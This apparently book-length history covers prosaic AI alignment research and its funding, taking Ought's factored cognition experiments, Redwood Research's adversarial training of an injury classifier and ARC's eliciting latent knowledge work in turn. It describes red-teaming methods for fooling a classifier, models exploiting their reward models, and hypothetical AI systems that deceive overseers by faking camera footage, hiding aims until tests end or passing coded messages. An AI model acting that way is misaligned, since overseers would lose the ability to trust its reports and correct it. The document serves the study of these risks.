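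| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method caught nearly all the false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. Ought chose the rules for combining the estimates after seeing the data, and used a different rule for each row. Under another rule it considered, only 55% of the results were correct.

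The comparison between the last two rows matters most for factored cognition, because the hypothesis predicts that people can handle harder questions by splitting them into more steps. The difference was one more true claim and one fewer false claim accepted, and the two sets of arguments were slightly different. Ought did not claim the difference was significant. Some judges in the last row had also seen more text.

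Some of the mistakes came from the lack of context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review showed that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the second expert could not fit the scattered evidence into a 200-character quotation. In other cases, the judges did not notice that an argument lacked crucial evidence.

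Longer arguments would make such errors more serious. Suppose judges accept each valid step 90% of the time and their errors are independent. An argument with four valid steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with 50 passes about 0.5% of the time. Asking more judges about each step helps if their mistakes are random, but not much if a misleading quotation fools most of them in the same way, as the one about "brats" might.

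Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle, because the judges disagreed so much. It planned to use larger arguments and better instructions, and hoped that people could eventually check claims about whole collections of books. It acknowledged two flaws in the design. Its own employees had written the claims and arguments, and many judges had seen several steps of the same argument.

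*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the results to alignment researchers. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was Ought's final report on the subject, since the results were not very conclusive and he could find no sign of the further experiments. Nobody had answered him by late 2025. The experiments neither confirmed the hypothesis nor came close to refuting it, because the arguments were very short and the judges had very little training.

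### What the funders paid for

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought in May 2018, two months after Yudkowsky's critique and before Ought had run any serious experiments. The $525,000 in general support, together with a separate grant from Christiano, would let Ought hire up to three people. Dewey investigated the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*. He had argued the year before that teaching AI systems to reason as people do was more promising than MIRI's research, and Ought was one of the few groups working on that approach.

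Open Philanthropy considered the research "both important and neglected". It trusted Christiano, who was excited about the plan, and it thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust. It also saw minor signs that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up programme. It did not expect many academic papers and would treat any as a bonus. Ought had hardly any results, which is normal for a new organisation, so the case for funding it rested on people and a research question.

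Christiano had devised the approach that Ought was testing, and he advised Open Philanthropy while sitting on Ought's board. His willingness to spend his own money is good evidence that he was sincere, but a funder that relied on his judgment got little independent advice about whether his idea would work.

Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewing the grant if Ought's research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Ought another $1 million over two years. In its short notice, it explained that the research was relevant to alignment but did not assess Ought's progress. It made another grant in January 2020, the month Ought published the film-review results. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives the amount as $1,593,333, which was set by the same committee votes as MIRI's grants.

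Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the January grant as $1,333,333 rather than $1,593,333. The $260,000 difference matches the amount that Ought (2020) credited to a partnership with Ben Delo in its February fundraising announcement. Open Philanthropy later explained that Moskovitz and Tuna covered Delo's share after the partnership fell through. The higher figure is therefore the right one, and Open Philanthropy's three grants to Ought total $3,118,333.

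| Donor, winter 2019–20 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy (both grants) | $2,593,333 |
| Paul Christiano | $900,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 |
| Others | $40,559 |

Christiano supplied almost a quarter of the $3.8 million. In 2019 he had called Ought probably the best way to turn an extra dollar into more AI safety. Ought was spending about $1 million a year at the time, so the new money could cover nearly four years at the same rate.

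### From experiments to Elicit

Ought had described itself to donors as an unusual mixture of research and product development, but after 2020 it focused mainly on its product. It built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find academic papers and extract information from them. The titles collected in LessWrong's *Ought* reflect this change, from *Factored Cognition* in 2018 to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* in 2020 and *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. In the 2022 post, Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun argued for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check, rather than training them only to get good results. In September 2023 Elicit separated from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

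Elicit still divided research into steps that a user could check, but it no longer tested whether very hard questions could be divided this way. In 2022 Christiano returned to the argument with Yudkowsky in the discussion of *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger. He thought language models had made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse, because they imitated people imperfectly but could still do useful work and broadly shared people's common-sense idea of what one ought to do. Soares still doubted that a group of harmless systems could divide up the hardest kinds of thinking, such as the insight needed for certain mathematical problems. Two years after Ought's last published experiment, he thought there was little evidence either way.

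Language models have since made some of these tests much cheaper. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant used language models to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model received little more than the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and produced one move. The researchers completed the puzzle without an error by taking repeated votes on every move. Mistakes therefore need not accumulate over a very long chain of steps, provided they are mostly random. But the researchers supplied the strategy, much as Christiano and colleagues had supplied the decompositions in 2018, so the models never had to work out how to split up an unfamiliar problem.

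Attempts to supervise individual steps have had mixed results. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained one model to score each step of a mathematical solution and another to score solutions by their final answers. When each was used to choose the best of many attempts, the step-scoring model picked a correct one for 78% of problems and the other model for 72%. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported less success with rewarding steps. Its researchers had trouble defining a step and checking whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the model that scored them. DeepSeek got strong results by rewarding correct final answers instead, the kind of training that Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned against.

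Models trained this way often break problems into parts without anyone showing them how. But a single model usually has access to all of its earlier steps, so its success is only weak evidence that workers who each saw one small piece could solve the same problem.

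## Redwood Research and training against rare failures

While Ought was moving towards its research assistant, Redwood Research, a new non-profit in Berkeley, took up another part of Christiano's plan. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that researchers would need to find the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. Redwood began practising this in August 2021 on a small language model that wrote fiction, under the rule that nobody in its stories should get hurt.

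Redwood had ten staff that October. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, ran it with Bill Zito and with Buck Shlegeris, who had suggested the format of Ought's relay experiment. Thomas, Christiano and Karnofsky made up the board. The founders described their approach as generally prosaic. They wanted to get theorists' ideas to work, because they thought AI companies would adopt a safety method more readily if somebody had already solved its practical problems.

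### Practising before the stakes are high

Most alignment experiments of the time measured a model's average behavior, which is a poor guide if a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described how ordinary training can miss such a failure if it is too rare to come up or occurs only in circumstances unlike the training examples. A system with hidden aims might even behave well until it could tell that the tests were over.

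In adversarial training, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that cause these failures, developers train the model on what they find, and the search begins again on the improved model. Reviewers must be able to recognise a failure, but they don't have to check every output. They might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system could produce hundreds of millions.

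The stories a 2021 language model wrote were harmless, so the reasons for funding the work concerned future systems. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) hoped that the techniques would be early steps towards ones that worked on dangerous systems, or at least a baseline for judging cleverer ideas. He also wanted people to be able to enforce worst-case limits on the most powerful systems at every point before AGI, which meant starting with existing systems. Christiano, who had proposed the project, wanted each leading AI company to have a large team that tried to provoke its models into deliberate harm. He thought this would go much better if the teams already had years of practice.

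Christiano also acknowledged that the project differed from the case of dangerous AI. A small model lets an injury through by mistake, whereas a treacherous system would cause harm deliberately when it had the chance. He guessed that such differences reduced the project's value by about half rather than a hundredfold, and warned readers that he might be biased.

### The injury filter

The choice of injuries was arbitrary. Redwood wanted a task that small models could do fairly well and that people without special training could judge. The model received three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury or make one worse. The labellers needed a rulebook to decide what counted as an injury. Damage to skeletons and robots did not, and the labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires and the Terminator did.

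The stories were fan fiction. The team had picked the files in alphabetical order, so an early version of the writing model was trained almost entirely on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a character had to give his name, the model wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time.

Redwood trained a second model, the classifier, to estimate how likely a continuation was to describe an injury. The system then generated continuations until the classifier accepted one. Redwood had planned to then train the writing model itself to avoid injuries, but later decided this mattered little. The early classifiers made some bad mistakes. One accepted "It had the effect that you'd expect" after a sentence in which the narrator shoots at a man.

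The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The team then attacked it in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier scored below 5%.
- OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce another 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of software, which produced 4,904 more. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most.

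Shlegeris noticed early on why it was hard to leave the search for the classifier's mistakes to a program. If a program can tell where the classifier is likely to be wrong, developers can run it alongside the classifier and correct those mistakes, which leaves only the ones the program cannot find.

### What adversarial training changed

To make the filter as safe as possible, Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold, the highest classifier score they would accept for a continuation, until lowering it further would have made the stories noticeably worse. The final threshold was roughly 0.2%. To measure quality, they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, so if people preferred the filtered ones 50% of the time, the filter did no harm.

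| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.174% | 0.18% |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Minutes to find a failure by hand | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes to find a failure with the software | 13 | 26 |

The filter was very reliable on ordinary stories, but it had been just as reliable before adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. The first version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, from May 2022, put the rate at 0.003% with the baseline classifier and 0.002% with the final one. Both estimates rested on two missed injuries, and their margins of error ran from zero to at least 0.005%.

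The margins were wide partly because some mistakes count for more than others. The system generates continuations until the classifier accepts one, so even a fight scene in which the classifier rejects nearly everything ends with an accepted sentence. If the classifier accepts a share p of the continuations for an opening, each accepted test sentence is therefore weighted by 1/p. A missed injury where p = 2% counts 50 times as much as one where every continuation passes. Ziegler and colleagues warned that they had probably seen too few of these rare, heavily weighted cases, and that the true failure rate could be substantially higher.

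Most of the system's reliability came from its strict threshold, which was practical because injuries were rare in fan fiction. According to Shlegeris, fewer than 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury, so the system could usually find another acceptable sentence. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether other writing tasks would allow such a strict threshold.

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool deliberately. Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, whether or not they used the software. Most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions did not fool the final classifier. The examples that did fool it fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were not new. These examples also tended to be milder. In the worst of ten that fooled the baseline, a character has lost a hand. In the worst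 of ten that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. One researcher rated the severity of these examples without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

Oliver Habryka, later a critic of RLHF, asked whether the project had worked at all. He had hoped that fooling the classifier would become many orders of magnitude harder. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into about nine days, but Habryka expected the first doubling to be by far the easiest. A team member agreed that they had hoped for more, but guessed that an unaided person would still need several hours to find a clear-cut failure, while most machine learning models were trivially easy to break.

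The evidence for the software also became weaker. The first version of the paper reported a tenfold gain, based on one contractor who found a failure every 20 minutes with the software and only one in three and a half hours without it. A larger comparison in the final version showed gains of about 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier.

### The team's correction

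In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, writing as dmz (2022), gave a much less favourable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but he wrote that they "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated the very bad ones. He regretted that Redwood's original announcement had given a misleading impression of success.

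Thomas had found one of the very bad failures after about 40 minutes with the software. In it, a man's eyes explode in the middle of a quiet garden scene and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance that the sentence described an injury, low enough to accept it. Ziegler also reported that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. Even at a threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a separate set of software-assisted rewrites, although most rewrites of this kind described injuries.

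Ziegler thought several choices had contributed. The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote borderline examples and the classifier never trained on the most blatant ones. During the software-assisted attack, the team updated the classifier only once, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text in the style of these attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries in general.

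The task was also a poor model of the danger. A classifier could fail because it had not understood the story. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from the improvement. When a reader gave the garden scene to GPT-3, it missed the injury if asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had designed the example to fool a different model. Ziegler wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, such as by hacking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false information, because a model that could do this should also be able to learn not to.

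Ziegler did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have produced a better result. This is fair, but the project still made little progress toward its original aim. It did give good evidence that a careful team could make many mistakes on a task that seemed simple, which is useful to know before the stakes are high.

Shlegeris was blunter in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a 2025 conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that Redwood published in January 2026. He said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". Anthropic had since built classifiers that stop its models from giving dangerous answers, and one of its researchers told him Redwood's paper had not influenced the classifiers much. Shlegeris wished Redwood had assumed its first attempt would be bad and begun with a one-month project. He said the team had felt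 pressure to look strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. He found Karnofsky the most helpful of the people who complained about the first announcement.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy had committed most of its funding for Redwood before any of this was clear. It lists its first four grants to Redwood under November 2021, about three months after the project began.

| Funder | Date | Amount |
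| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, four grants | November 2021 | $9,420,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By July 2022 | Nearly $1,300,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | $10,700,000 over 18 months |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $5,300,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million in total, all of it general support. MIRI received $14.6 million in general support from 2016 to 2020, and Ought received about $3.1 million in all.

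Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation of MIRI, also investigated the first four grants. In public, Open Philanthropy explained the $9.42 million by describing Redwood as a new institution that did alignment research to reduce global catastrophic risks. It did not mention the injury project, any reservations or how it had chosen the amount, although it had published a long review to explain a $500,000 grant to MIRI. It was just as brief about the $10.7 million in 2022. When it announced the $5.3 million in 2023, after Ziegler's correction, it did not comment on the results.

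Open Philanthropy may have investigated Redwood thoroughly even though its explanation was short. It had unusually good access, since Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board and many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. But outsiders could not check Open Philanthropy's reasoning, and these ties made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge Redwood independently.

Redwood spent part of its funding on field-building. About a third paid for Constellation, an office that also housed people from the Alignment Research Center, OpenAI and other organisations. In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive training in machine learning. Shlegeris later estimated that 70% of the motivation for the training was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well. He believed that many participants, perhaps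 most, had gone on to work in the field, though some would have done so anyway. Counting the grants entirely as prosaic alignment research therefore overstates the yearly totals for such work.

### The 2023 critique

In spring 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood. Omega thought Redwood had done some useful research, but much less than its funding should have bought. By its estimate, Redwood had 3.5 times the yearly funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley but did not produce 3.5 times as much. Omega acknowledged that Redwood compared better by headcount, because the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment. Redwood also paid its junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while academic researchers in the area earned $40,000 to $50,000.

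The figure of 3.5 looks too high. Thomas objected that a third of the money was for Constellation, as Omega's critique had noted. The August 2022 grant was also meant to last 18 months. Without Constellation's share, the grant comes to about $4.8 million a year, 1.6 times the roughly $3 million that Omega cited for the Berkeley centre. Redwood was still expensive for an organisation less than two years old.

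Omega also argued that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which gave him or her about as much experience as a new PhD. Omega thought that more senior staff would have foreseen the injury project's failure. Researchers had tried for almost a decade to protect image classifiers from barely visible changes to a picture, and on a standard test the best classifiers still got fewer than half of the altered pictures right. Redwood's problem was harder because it allowed its attackers to write anything.

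Thomas replied that the team had read this research and consulted experts before it started. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood and had been one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, defended the choice of problem, pointing out that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood's mistake was attempting two hard things at once, by allowing unrestricted attacks and choosing a kind of failure that only people could judge. After the paper, Redwood tried simpler tasks for several months and then gave up. Steinhardt thought it could have reached that decision in one or two months, and that unfamiliarity with earlier research caused some of the delay. His account is more convincing than Omega's or Thomas's because it explains why reading the literature had not been enough.

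Thomas conceded a good deal about staffing. About ten people had left, some in layoffs, and Omega had heard of burnout, job trials that lasted up to four months, and dismissals with little warning. Thomas said Redwood's most important error was growing too quickly, and he regretted its effect on people who had worked there. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. Thomas agreed that Redwood produced too little research, but he thought Omega had overlooked Redwood's best work, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network.

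Omega suspected that conflicts of interest had helped an immature organisation get so much money. Besides Karnofsky's seat on the board, it reported personal relationships between Redwood's leaders and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. The warnings Thomas described suggest that Open Philanthropy's staff could be critical in private, but those warnings did not stop Redwood from growing too fast on its money. A separate reply, *against anonymous hit pieces*, objected that the accused should be able to face their accusers. Omega's anonymity makes its reports about working conditions hard to assess, but much of the rest concerned public grants and papers, and Thomas confirmed several of the main complaints.

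One commenter argued that even if grantmakers' time was scarcer than money, Open Philanthropy had probably spent more of that time on Redwood than on most grantees, while giving nothing to some academics who seemed to the commenter to be obvious choices. By then Redwood had largely abandoned adversarial training for research on the inner workings of neural networks, and it later moved on to other ways of reducing the risks from powerful AI.

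## The Alignment Research Center and worst-case theory for machine learning

Ought and Redwood tested parts of Christiano's plan with experiments, while his non-profit, the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, did almost entirely theoretical work. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on 27 April that he was working there full-time. That December he and Mark Xu were its only research staff, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*.

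The work was still prosaic alignment because the two researchers wanted to align systems trained much like existing ones. A definition limited to experiments would exclude this work by Paul Christiano, who had made the case for prosaic alignment in 2016.

### Three requirements

When a reader asked how it differed from groups such as MIRI, the Alignment Research Center listed three requirements for a solution:

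- It must be competitive, so that aligned systems are not much weaker than unaligned ones.
- It must keep working however far developers scale up machine learning.
- It must work in every plausible situation the researchers can think of, whatever machine learning systems turn out to learn.

The centre's demand that a method work in every plausible situation explains its lack of experiments. An experiment shows how a method behaves on one model. The centre could reject a method just by describing a plausible model on which the method would fail, and it could do this for virtually every idea it had.

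The centre called its style "algorithm-first" and MIRI's "understanding-first". The centre started with a specific training procedure and looked for ways to break it, whereas MIRI's work on agent foundations tried to clarify the concepts first. The centre put off questions about decision theory or the nature of agency until a particular procedure raised them. It still expected to face many of the same issues as MIRI, and some of the closest earlier work on its main problem had come from MIRI.

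The centre understood that most MIRI researchers thought its goal was unachievable without a philosophical breakthrough. It put its own chances of success at "perhaps" 50-50. It saw several possible approaches, had not come across a clear explanation of why they must fail, and knew of very little earlier work on worst-case methods. The shortage of earlier work is weak grounds for optimism, since it also means few people had looked for a fundamental obstacle.

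### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied these requirements to one problem. They imagined a vault that protects a diamond with so many sensors and machines that no person knows how to operate them all, so an AI system runs it. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many such series and carries out one whose predicted footage would look good to people.

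Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or feed the camera a false picture and produce footage that looks just as good. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough system could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues did not want people to have to keep adding sensors to catch tampering by their own security system.

However, if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They wanted to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer simple questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

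The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer themselves. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers as people. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can understand.

The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. An honest reporter finds out where the predictor thinks the diamond is and translates this into human terms. A human simulator looks at the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?":

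| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The honest reporter and the human simulator disagree only when the thief fakes the picture, and people cannot label that case correctly because the picture fools them too. The training data therefore gives the honest reporter no advantage. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies those mistakes.

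Better data would help only up to a point. For example, a trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and this person exploits one that the watchers do not think of. A reporter that imitates the watchers would get the answer wrong, but one that imitates an extremely thorough watcher, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. That second reporter could still miss a later attack that relies on physics no human understands.

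Christiano's earlier proposals do not solve this either. Suppose iterated amplification works perfectly, so that people with AI assistants can do science much faster. The predictor may still have learned things that these people could discover only with far more computing power than it took to train the predictor. For instance, it may take much less computing power to train a model that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why. A competitive method cannot use that much extra computing power. This problem would have remained even if Ought had shown that people can break any hard question into easier ones.

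To make such arguments precise, Christiano and colleagues usually assumed that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of facts in which arrows show what depends on what, with probabilities attached. The predictor's network might include what is at every point in space, while the person's might include only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. An honest reporter has to translate correctly between the two.

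Real neural networks are much messier than this. Christiano and colleagues replied that a tidy way of reasoning should not force a reporter to lie, so a method that fails in the tidy case probably has a flaw that would matter elsewhere. They accepted that messiness might change the scale at which the flaw appears. A method that fails above a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the tidy case might work up to a trillion in a real system. That difference would matter a great deal to a company that wants to make its next model safe, but it does not help someone who needs a method that works at every scale.

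### One fix and its counterexample

The centre's researchers structured their work as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a dishonest one. The builder can object that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another method.

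One proposal relied on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to work out the diamond's location before its final step, producing the footage. An honest reporter needs only the location, while a human simulator normally needs the finished footage, since what people believe depends on what they see. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. The builder also penalises the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

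The following example adds invented numbers to one from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the predictor works through a burglary in 100 steps. The robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at step 40, and the screen rips at step 90. An honest reporter can answer "no" at step 40, but a human simulator has to wait until step 90 to find out whether people will notice. Both answers are correct, but the honest reporter needs less than half as much of the predictor's work, so training that penalises using more of it would favour honesty here.

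The breaker then describes a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is safe. In training, people's beliefs are correct, so this never produces a wrong answer. It also sometimes saves time. Suppose that the predictor has established by step 20 that people will see nothing wrong, but does not establish until step 40 that the diamond really is safe. This reporter gives the right answer using half as many predictor steps, so the penalty is now lower for the wrong reporter.

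The harm comes later, when a more careful robber tampers with the camera at step 20 so that it will always show a diamond. He will take the real diamond at step 40, but only if nobody can ever find out. At step 20 it is already clear that people will not believe there was a theft, though it is not yet clear whether there will be one. The reporter stops at step 20 and answers that the diamond is safe.

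This counterexample was enough to defeat the proposal under the centre's rules because the situation was possible. It does not show whether a real model would learn the shortcut, or how likely that is. Such a strict rule lets researchers reject ideas quickly on paper, but it may also reject methods that would work well on the systems people actually build. Christiano and colleagues defended the rule by arguing that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

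They tried several other penalties. Penalising complicated reporters fails if the predictor is so large that an honest translation is more complicated than a simulation of a person. They had more hope for checking that a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations, since a dishonest reporter might need a lot of computation to keep them consistent. They could not rule out that such checks would work, but suspected that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass them.

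Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. All three researchers were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role by proposing strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample the centre had already described, even if a new one defeated it. A strategy that was new to the centre and looked especially promising, or took a new idea to break, could win $50,000. A major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute.

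Karnofsky entered the ELK contest and, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, encouraged others to do the same. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his proposals would have won $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on the centre's board.

By the deadline in February the centre had received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the proposals surprised the centre, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It published counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

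One of the winners, Sam Marks, wanted reporters to be continuous, meaning that their answers should not change abruptly when the world changes slightly. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers would hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but a human simulator's would switch from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise sudden switches.

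To apply the penalty, developers need to know when two situations are similar. They could check whether the predictor represents them in similar ways, but this test could mislead them if the predictor uses something like sentences to represent the world. Adding the word "not" to a sentence greatly changes its meaning while barely changing the text. An honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly in response to such a small difference, so a human simulator might give answers that change more smoothly.

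The most popular approach was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True information about the world should be more useful than a list of human beliefs. However, a reporter could pass information to the second AI in code by making up answers about things people do not know, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The organisers could exclude questions that were obviously irrelevant, but some uncertainty would remain in any case where tampering was possible.

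The contest got many capable people to work on the problem, including Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, and Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind. Jacob Hilton, another winner, later joined the centre. The contest produced some new tricks and counterexamples, but no method that met the centre's standard. The proposals were similar, perhaps because there are few simple ideas to find, or because everyone had started from the same report. Other groups later took up the problem, including the non-profit EleutherAI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

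In a December 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture doubted that researchers could get good feedback on such abstract work. Christiano answered that most of the plausible approaches could be tried on models that were not yet dangerous. For example, if a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand those of existing models.

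Alfour also pointed out that an AI system might take notes on the internet, so that some of its thinking happened outside the model. Christiano agreed in principle that even a model with pencil and paper could do some of its thinking outside itself. Such a system could deliberately take power from people without the model representing that fact. This is a serious limit on eliciting latent knowledge, because a reporter can only report what the model represents.

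### Who paid

The centre opened in April 2021. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in general support in March 2022, followed by $1.25 million over two years that November. These are the only two grants to the centre on Open Philanthropy's list, and both came too late to count towards its spending on prosaic alignment in 2021.

| Funder | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 |
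| FTX Foundation | 2022 | $1,250,000 (later returned) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | October 2022 | $72,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years |
| Jaan Tallinn | December 2022 | $2,180,000 |

The figures for Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund come from OpenBook, a database of donations, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. OpenBook lists no donations to the centre before March 2022. But it leaves out the FTX grant and the larger one from Open Philanthropy, so it is clearly incomplete, and an unlisted donor could have funded the centre in 2021. Christiano may have paid the costs himself, as he had helped to fund Ought, but this is only a guess.

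The sum was small. Intellispect, a website that summarises tax filings, puts the centre's 2022 spending at $1.4 million and reports that spending had roughly tripled each year, which implies that the centre spent less than $500,000 in 2021. Its income in 2022 was $4.5 million. The prizes alone cost slightly more than Open Philanthropy's first grant.

The Alignment Research Center received a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the centre said it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return it. It found the decision easy because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. Open Philanthropy gave the centre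 the same amount in the month FTX collapsed and may have been replacing the lost money, though it did not say so.

Open Philanthropy explained each of its grants in a few sentences. It said the centre was looking for strategies that industry could adopt today and that would also work for future systems. It did not discuss the worst-case method or the even odds of success. As with Redwood, Open Philanthropy had close ties to the centre it was judging, since Karnofsky was on its board and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had helped to write *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

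Not all of the money from 2022 went to theory. The centre also had a team led by Beth Barnes, ARC Evals, which tested whether advanced AI models had dangerous abilities. In 2023 the team became an independent organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to Grantable, another website that summarises tax filings, the centre made a single grant of about $4.5 million in 2024. METR is the most likely recipient. If so, some of the donations to the centre paid for evaluations.

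### From honest answers to explanations

By the end of 2022 the centre had changed its approach. LessWrong's *Eliciting latent knowledge* dates Christiano's essay "Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK" to 25 November. He no longer wanted to translate everything the predictor knew. Researchers would instead explain why it normally expects the camera to show a diamond, which is that a diamond is sitting in front of a working camera. An alarm would go off if the predictor later made the same prediction for a different reason, even if nobody understood the new reason.

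For this, the centre needed an exact account of what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour. Mathematical proof is usually too demanding a standard for a large neural network, so Christiano, Xu and their colleague Eric Neyman studied a looser kind of argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which the centre released that November. In such an argument, one assumes that two things are unrelated until one finds a reason to think otherwise.

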